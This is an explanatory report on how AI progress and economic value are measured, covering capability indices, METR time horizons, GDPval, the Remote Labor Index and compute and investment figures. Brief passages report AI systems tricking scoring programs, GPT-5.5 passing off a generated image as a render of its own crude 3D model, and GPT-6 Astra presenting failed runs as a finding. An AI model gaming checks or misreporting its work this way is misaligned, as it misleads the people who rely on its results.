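Saturation makes it hard to compare models over long periods, because an old model and a new one have rarely been tested on the same useful benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by linking benchmarks through the models that were tested on several of them. Similarly, if one group of students takes an easy exam, another takes a hard exam, and a few take both, the results of those few show how much harder the second exam is. This makes it possible to compare students who took different exams.

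Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Much weaker models score close to zero and much stronger ones close to 100%, and a larger α makes the rise between them steeper. On a hypothetical benchmark with *D* = 2 and α = 4, GPT-4, which has an estimated capability of 1.60, would score 17%. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, with an estimated capability of 2.65, would score 93%.

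Only the scores are known, so a computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from them, adjusting them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible combinations were missing. Many sets of estimates would fit the scores equally well. For instance, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. The published ECI uses the same approach with rescaled numbers, so its zero and the size of its units are arbitrary.

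On this scale, the best models improved steadily, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The method did not assume this or any other pattern of change in capability over time.

The index assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their estimated capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while several of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The index probably also overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet scored well. And if most of the tests it combines are in coding and mathematics, it will mainly measure those skills.

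### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

Zhu's study of August 2026, whose structural and predictive tests gave conflicting results about economic benchmarks, also shows how much a single number leaves out. The data came from a public leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as of 6 July 2026. They cover 421 configurations, each a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so one model can appear several times. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

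Models that do well on one of the twelve benchmarks tend to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs. Factor analysis estimates a few hidden quantities that could produce such a pattern. When Zhu extracted three of these factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. A model's release date alone explained about half of the variation in this first factor (R² = 0.505).

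Zhu then removed the part of each score that release date predicts and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. Zhu reported a failed test because the analysis plan required a fall of at least 15 points. The 95% interval was wide, from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. With one entry per model instead of one per configuration, the fall was 24.1 points. Newer models are better, so removing the time trend also removes real differences in capability. But a ranking of models released many months apart largely reflects their age, and a buyer learns more by comparing models released within a few months of each other.

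In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the four economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Under the plan's rule, a second factor counts only if it explains more variation than the same analysis would find in random numbers. The threshold was 1.57, on a scale where each benchmark contributes 1, and the second factor reached only 0.91. When Zhu kept three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks grouped together on one of them, but this result was exploratory and did not meet the plan's rule.

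For the predictive test, Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. On the four economic benchmarks, a plain average of the other eleven explained 77.1% of the variation in scores, and a three-factor summary explained 80.8%. With scores standardised to a variance of 1, the three-factor summary reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks. The plain average did better under prediction methods based on decision trees, though these methods fitted the data less well.

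The two results are compatible. The structural test can detect only a large block of shared variation, and 96 configurations is a small sample for that purpose, whereas the predictive test can detect a small gain in accuracy. The three-factor summary also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average (0.048). A single index therefore loses some information about both the economic benchmarks and the others, and the study gives no good reason to think that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. Zhu did not hide all four economic benchmarks at once, which would have been a stricter test.

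Zhu predicted only other benchmark scores, so even the 77.1% does not measure how well any of these scores would forecast output, wages or the speed of research.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A score of 2.65 on a capability index means little to most people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed a unit that is easier to interpret, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The resulting chart became very influential. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

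METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on tasks. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. METR then runs the model six times on each task and checks for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

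The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which is also S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, so that each doubling of length counts the same. Suppose a model has even odds of completing a four-hour task, and its odds halve each time the task's length doubles. Its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is then 4 / (4 + *t*).

| Time a skilled person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
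|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% time horizon of four hours and an 80% time horizon of one hour. Extending the same curve gives a 99% time horizon of 2.4 minutes. The 99% horizon would matter most for many jobs, but METR does not report it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed similar trends.

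The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may complete some of them every time and others never. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks it always completes can therefore rely on the model more than the 50% figure suggests.

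### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR was running short of tasks that the best models could not do. In January it enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In May, when it added results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November METR published results from a new set of tasks, many of them much longer than earlier ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the 50% time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase each year. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR estimated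 a time horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025.

The original chart, which covered 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months. The earlier estimates varied a good deal with the period and the tasks, so comparing them with the newer figure does not establish that progress has nearly doubled in speed.

| Period over which METR fitted the trend | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 set of 228 tasks |
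|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The new set had no results for the oldest models, so the first row uses their old estimates in both columns. The new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, mostly because they lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR concluded that the added tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The November figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is between the January estimates for the two more recent periods. The evidence for faster progress since 2023 or 2024 is therefore fairly good, but the update does not show a further acceleration during 2026.

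METR also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. Staff judged none of the designs good enough, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. But the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another of the tasks. Faisal adds that there are only a few such tasks, so it is hard to estimate how quickly models are improving at them.

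A time horizon is an average over one collection of tasks, and other collections give very different results. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents could already recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks, but were much weaker when they had to plan strategically, act stealthily or anticipate an opponent.

### How closely the tasks resemble work

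Critics object that METR's tasks are unlike real jobs. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program scores the result for tasks in the main collection. Most work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project, and often nobody can say precisely what a good result would be.

METR accepts much of this. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. In its own studies, agents did worse on messier tasks. But it found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons differed widely. That makes METR's chart better evidence of the direction of progress than of what a model can do in a particular workplace. The gap between the chart and real work may be large, as Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts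 in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside AI companies are far shorter.

In software, automatic scores can be checked against the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes to merge into a project. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a problem from an open-source project and grades its solution by running the project's tests. The summary *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) reports that in METR's research, maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, for reasons including poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions.

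If that proportion held for a model with a SWE-bench score of 70%, maintainers would accept its solutions to only about 35% of the problems. The rejected half may still be useful, since a programmer might fix a clumsy change in a few minutes, and a model could revise its work after reading the maintainer's comments. But these fixes take someone's time, which the benchmark score doesn't measure. This is one reason Demirer and colleagues could find a huge rise in lines of code and a small one in published releases.

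The same problem occurs outside SWE-bench. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the whole result instead of using automated scoring. Tracking the share of changes that maintainers accept alongside the test score would show whether the gap between the two is closing. That share is also a closer measure of output than a test score or a time horizon.

### How precise the figures are

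Time-horizon estimates have wide uncertainty intervals. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times with the original tasks.

The intervals are wide because few tasks are long enough to test the best models. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post about the original collection, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. One or two extra successes on these tasks would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon, and a company could try to achieve them by training on similar problems. METR has responded by adding longer tasks, but these are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist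 work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

METR has therefore relied increasingly on estimates of how long people would take to complete tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January collection, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November collection are estimates too. So the working-week figure is less reliable than the one-hour figure for early 2025.

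The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR thinks its human times are probably too long for professionals who already know a project, which would make the horizons too long as well.

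The trend holds because such errors mostly change all horizons by the same proportion. If every human time were twice too long, horizons of 2 and 16 hours would really be 1 and 8 hours, and both pairs are three doublings apart. The trend would change if the errors grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, which the public data can't rule out. Those tasks would then take a typical professional longer than recorded, and AI would be improving faster than METR's chart shows.

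### What an equal step means

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, accepts that scores can usually rank models but argues that they can't show how much better one is than another. Better data would not solve this problem. To say that AI is accelerating or slowing down, we need an interval scale, on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. AI capability has no such scale, unlike temperature, where one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in heat. A rise from 0% to 5% on a test of making scientific breakthroughs, for example, could matter far more than a rise from 50% to 90%.

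The formulas of Ho and colleagues make the difficulty concrete. They found that their capability scores predict METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), better than most single benchmarks do. Their fitted relationship is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

The table applies it to GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and an imaginary successor that improves by about the same amount again. The last column uses the invented benchmark from earlier, with *D* = 2 and α = 4.

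| Model | Capability | Predicted time horizon | Score on the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 23 minutes | 59% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 2.65 | 3 hours | 93% |
| Imaginary successor | 3.20 | 23 hours | 99% |

All three columns describe the same models, but progress looks different in each. On the capability scale, the two steps are practically equal, so progress looks steady. The time horizon rises by less than three hours in the first step and by 20 hours in the second, so progress appears to accelerate sharply. The benchmark score rises by 34 points and then by 6, so progress appears to slow sharply.

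METR's use of human time partly answers Lewis, because an hour of skilled work, unlike a point on an index, has a meaning outside the test. METR also defends the exponential trend, saying that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola and that METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. These replies support a claim about the length of tasks, but they don't show whether going from 16-hour to 32-hour tasks is a bigger advance than going from one hour to two. That depends on how much of the work people want done comes in tasks of each length.

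## Tests built from paid work

Building a benchmark from work that people do for money brings it closer to economic value. Three examples are OpenAI's GDPval, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, and APEX-Agents from the company Mercor. All three test whether a model can produce work of a professional standard, but none measures whether any firm produced more, or employed fewer people, as a result.

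### Where the tasks come from

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Together, these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a price quotation for medical equipment. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which. The headline score is usually the share of comparisons the model wins or ties.

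Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) mostly by buying finished projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Each of the 240 projects includes the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but a few large projects raise both averages, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200. Three graders compare the AI's files with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most graders judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

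RLI leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and those whose results take time to appear. Graders must also be able to inspect the work in a web browser, which favours design, video, audio and architecture. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares these two tests with APEX-Agents, a set of tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The model has to find what it needs among many irrelevant files, including duplicates and half-finished projects for other clients. These professionals used language models to help make the tasks harder, so the tasks may be less typical of ordinary work.

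| | GDPval | RLI | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio | Short written answers |
| Grading | Experts compare AI and human work | Trained graders compare AI and human work | An AI model checks the answer against a list of required facts |
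| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

### Why GDPval scores rose first

When OpenAI released GDPval in autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with human work. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). That score is close to saturation, because some human work leaves little room for improvement and experts often disagree about which version is better.

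Later results come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. An AI judge compares models with one another without seeing the human work, so the ratings don't measure how often a model matches a professional. Claude Fable 5 led in June 2026 with a rating of 1932 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 later led a revised version with 1861. The two versions use different scales, so the lower rating doesn't indicate a decline.

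Brand and Burnham attribute RLI's much lower scores partly to its longer projects and partly to models' weakness with images, sound and video. Later evidence counts against project length as a cause. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models' success on RLI did not fall as human completion time rose, so a time horizon can't summarise the results. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

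The type of output is a better explanation. Graders of the first RLI round judged 45.6% of the AI's submissions poor in quality, 35.7% incomplete and 17.6% affected by corrupted files, with some in more than one category. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house changed its appearance between views. Many failures occurred because agents could not see or hear their mistakes and correct them. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts made with code.

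All-or-nothing scoring also keeps RLI scores low for a long time and then lets them rise quickly. Suppose a client has ten requirements and rejects any project that misses one, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each. If that chance is 50%, the client accepts about 0.1% of the model's projects. At 80% the client accepts about 11%, and at 95% about 60%.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Projects that meet all ten |
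|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Raising the success rate on each requirement from 80% to 90% more than triples the share of acceptable projects. The numbers are only illustrative, because real requirements are not independent, but steady improvement in the parts of a job can similarly look like a sudden jump in automation.

### What changed between RLI rounds

When RLI launched in October 2025, an agent called Manus had the best automation rate, at 2.5%. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Its newsletter, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, had earlier reported 16.1% for Fable 5. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the earlier figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the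 test.

Scores have since risen much further. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, dates the model's release to 9 November 2026 and lists 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra from the same comparison. The best score has therefore doubled about every three months since the test launched. That pace can't last much longer, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

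Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals. With 240 projects, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either side of 15.8%, and about 6 either side of 41.3%. The rise since launch is far too large to be due to chance. But the 2-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 amounts to only five projects, which is too few to rank them.

The agents' working conditions also changed. In the original round, according to Brand and Burnham, they had one hour per project and little relevant software, and Scale Labs set a spending limit of $30. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when a task needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. The spending limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more per token. The Center also ran the models in Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools their developers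 sell, and added a second agent that criticised each piece of work until it accepted the work or the money ran out.

Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore probably reflects better conditions. Better models also seem to have mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% even though the evaluators had already extended the time limit and installed more software. In July, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 under conditions that differed mainly in the spending limit. Running an older model under the July conditions would show how much of the improvement came from each source. The 41.3% is comparable with the earlier figures only if Anthropic used similar conditions and equally strict graders.

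The spending limits also show why an automation rate doesn't measure cost savings. If every attempt used the full $150, each acceptable project would cost about $950 at a success rate of 15.8%, compared with the freelancers' average of $633. Most attempts cost less than the limit, but the client must still check them all.

RLI's measure of savings, called "autoflation", leaves out the money spent on failed attempts. Suppose a client has ten projects that would each cost $200 from a freelancer, and an AI that charges $50 per attempt can complete two of them. Autoflation counts $100 for the two successes and $1,600 for freelancers to do the rest, a saving of 15% on the original $2,000. A client who tried the AI on all ten would pay $500 for the attempts and the same $1,600 for freelancers, which is 5% more than hiring freelancers from the start. The client would save 15% only by knowing in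 advance which two projects the AI could complete.

### The limits of AI graders

Because human grading is slow and expensive, the Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI agent could replace it. The agent opened both versions of a project and judged whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted the agent's strictness until its average acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human graders' 3.3%, then used it to grade two newer models.

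| Model | Human graders | AI grader | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% | None, by design |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

Other reasonable levels of strictness gave similar results, with overestimates of about 3 times for GPT-5.5 and 2.5 times for Opus 4.8. The AI grader still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). But by its scores, Opus 4.8 completed nearly six times as many projects as the earlier models, compared with 2.5 times as many according to the human graders.

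One project shows how such errors arise. A client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of that model. A grader can discover the substitution only by opening and inspecting the 3D file in suitable software, which is the kind of work that AI agents do worst. An AI grader may therefore become less accurate as models get better at making unfinished work look finished.

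OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. These averages don't show whether the grader favours newer models, even though the gap is only five points. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for experts. APEX-Agents relies entirely on an AI grader, which Brand and Burnham find reasonable because it checks specific facts rather than judging overall quality.

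Human graders have limits too. RLI's graders spent an average of 11 minutes comparing a project's two versions, with a maximum of 20. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly all the AI's work failed. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

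### Covering every occupation at low cost

Paying experts to write tasks limits how many occupations a test can cover. GDPval's 44 occupations are fewer than 5% of those in the United States. Wan and colleagues built a set of tests, EconEvals, that spans all 1,016 occupations in the US Department of Labor's database. They estimate that its questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's.

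The researchers took some questions from about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations, which they matched to the database's 2,087 work activities, such as maintaining medical records. This search found enough questions for only 143 activities. They estimate that a search costing 300 times as much could have covered 806. To fill the gaps, they had a language model play a worker in an interview about saving time with a chatbot, then generated questions from the interview. In the published results, an AI judge compared ten models' answers with those of o3-mini, an older OpenAI model.

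EconEvals keeps its cost low by being less realistic. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval has better tasks, which require models to use tools and produce finished work. For example, a GDPval task might require a legal brief, while an EconEvals question covers only the research for it.

Wan and colleagues also tested whether their questions could predict GDPval scores. For 43 of GDPval's occupations, they compared how the two tests ranked the same models and found an average rank correlation of 0.67. With five models, a correlation of 0.7 could mean that the best model on one test came third on the other, while the models in second and third place each moved up one.

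In most comparisons, EconEvals predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general capability benchmarks did, though only seven of nine results were statistically significant. Questions about a particular occupation therefore seem to add some information, but the evidence for a large advantage is weak. Because GDPval is itself a benchmark, these results don't show whether EconEvals predicts output or employment, which Wan and colleagues leave to future research.

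EconEvals also includes the exposure estimates that Wan and colleagues made by simulating workers. Earlier methods used a fixed list of AI capabilities to rate how much time AI could save on a task. In the simulation, a language model divided each task into steps and estimated how much time a chatbot would save on each one. The results can differ widely. For restaurant hosts who take reservations, the older method predicted a saving of 80% to 100%, and the simulation predicted 0% to 25%. A chatbot on its own can't update the waiting list or call guests when a table is free.

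According to the simulation, workers in 46.6% of occupations could save at least a quarter of their time on at least half of their tasks. The older method gave 68.7%, so the choice of method alone changes the result by 22 percentage points. Neither figure comes from timing real workers. The simulation covers only chatbots, so it probably understates how much time agents that can operate other software could save.

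### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which is more realistic than a list of self-contained tasks. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI several tasks from his job, and it failed them all. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, describes a larger attempt that covered five categories of regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch held them to the same standards as its employees.

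Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They may have met mostly the easier requirements, so this doesn't necessarily mean they could do 65% of the work. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. For example, they suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

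Some of the mistakes would have misled a careless reader. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models with a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to understand, while an Epoch designer made a simple, clear one.

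Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all the work if an employee had submitted it. A score of 65% on the requirements therefore meant an automation rate of zero. The work could still be useful as a first draft, but someone would have to find and fix each mistake. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and again none met the standard.

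The score also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. Staff now partly automate that step. Removing solved tasks keeps a test difficult, but it lowers the average and leaves out the clearest evidence of real-world impact. A list of removed tasks would be worth publishing next to the score. Epoch is a single, small research organisation, so these results are weak evidence of how well AI would do in a hospital or a law firm.

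### Is GDPval a leading indicator?

Patwardhan and colleagues describe usage figures and GDP as lagging indicators. They propose using GDPval to assess AI's economic relevance before most firms have adopted the technology. But Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* objects that models matched experts on GDPval soon after its release, while AI's economic effects remained muted.

This objection is weak on its own because only a few months had passed. But OpenAI's paper doesn't say how long a delay to expect for AI, so the lack of an effect could never count against GDPval, however much time passed.

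Brand and Burnham make a better argument, which resembles the criticism of METR's tasks. GDPval supplies all the information that each task requires, apart from what a web search can find, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is, which files matter and which company policies apply. OpenAI's own experiment supports this criticism, since models did worse when the instructions contained less context.

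GDPval also allows no interaction. In ordinary work, people ask questions, show drafts and respond to feedback. Leaving this out could make models look better than they are, because the test doesn't show when they fail to ask for missing information. It could also make them look worse, because they get no feedback that would help them fix a poor first attempt.

Checking a model's work matters most for productivity. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries a model, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result is unsatisfactory. Suppose the task takes seven hours by hand, reviewing takes one hour and the model succeeds half the time. The expected time is then 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours, which makes the expert 1.56 times as fast. If reviewing takes three hours, the expected time is 6.5 hours and the expert is only 1.08 times as fast, even though the model's GDPval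 score is the same.

RLI and APEX-Agents also give the model a single set of instructions and no feedback. But a self-contained brief is more realistic for freelance projects than for office work, and in APEX-Agents the model has to search through disorganised files. Brand and Burnham expect models that score higher on all three tests to be more useful, mainly because people will hand separate tasks to AI and spend more of their own time planning and checking.

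GDPval is therefore a plausible leading indicator of time savings on separate tasks, but a poor indicator of whether AI can replace whole jobs. Epoch's results fit this view. Eight months after a model scored 74% on GDPval, newer models still produced nothing in Epoch's test that it would have accepted from an employee. A proper test of GDPval's predictive value would compare models' scores in each of its 44 occupations with later changes in output per hour and employment in those occupations.

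## Compute, investment, prices and revenue

Benchmarks measure what AI can do, while compute, investment, prices and revenue measure what companies put into AI and what customers pay for it. These figures don't saturate as benchmark scores do, and some come from company accounts. But none of them measures output, productivity or welfare directly. Companies pay for computers before anyone benefits from them, and a sale shows only that the customer was willing to pay.

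### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For a language model, a common approximation is

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each training token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would take about 35 days.

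More compute has generally produced more capable models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling the key to AI progress, though it also calls algorithms and data crucial. Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores roughly follow an S-shaped curve as compute increases, so extra compute adds few points when scores are already near the maximum.

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability also falls over time. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100 units of compute to train today would take about 33 units next year and 11 the year after. Compute is therefore a better guide to capability when comparing models of the same age than models released years apart.

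Training compute also excludes the computing done when people use a model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* acknowledges that extra computing during use often seems more efficient than extra reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve that way. Two models with equal training compute can therefore perform differently if one uses more computing on each problem. A count of operations also doesn't fully describe the hardware that runs the models, because memory and communication between chips matter too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

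The link from training compute to real-world impact is even less direct. A company can use the same amount of compute to train a model that reaches millions of people or one it never releases. Experiments that compare how fast people work when using models of different sizes test this link more directly. The main advantage of compute as an indicator is that it moves early, since companies must secure chips before training a model.

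### Data-centre investment

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Spending on building and equipping a data centre counts as investment when it happens, before any user benefits. Suppose a US company spends $10 billion on a data centre, with $4 billion going to American construction and equipment and $6 billion to imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion, whether or not anyone later uses the data centre.

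Carollo and colleagues attribute the sharp rise in data-centre investment to "current and expected future demand" for AI services. Investment is therefore partly a forecast by people with money at stake, which makes it more informative than an opinion poll, although investors can all be wrong at once. Carollo and colleagues also report that the boom has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs, so part of the extra spending reflects higher prices rather than more capacity.

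Commitments to future spending reveal even more about expectations, but their totals are easy to misread without the period they cover. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the company's latest quarterly pace, but the commitments cover about two decades. Spread evenly, they would come to $45 billion a year, though the actual payments may be uneven. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 was not far below that, at an annual pace of almost $40 billion.

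Adding up such figures across companies can count the same computers twice, once when a cloud company buys them and again when an AI company rents them. The price of the same amount of compute also varies with the contract. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year deals. Some of the growth in its spending therefore reflects the higher price of short-term compute.

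### The falling price of capability

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI). They used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on each at different dates over the previous three years. The cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which leaves about a thirteenth of the original cost after a year (0.53⁴ = 0.079).

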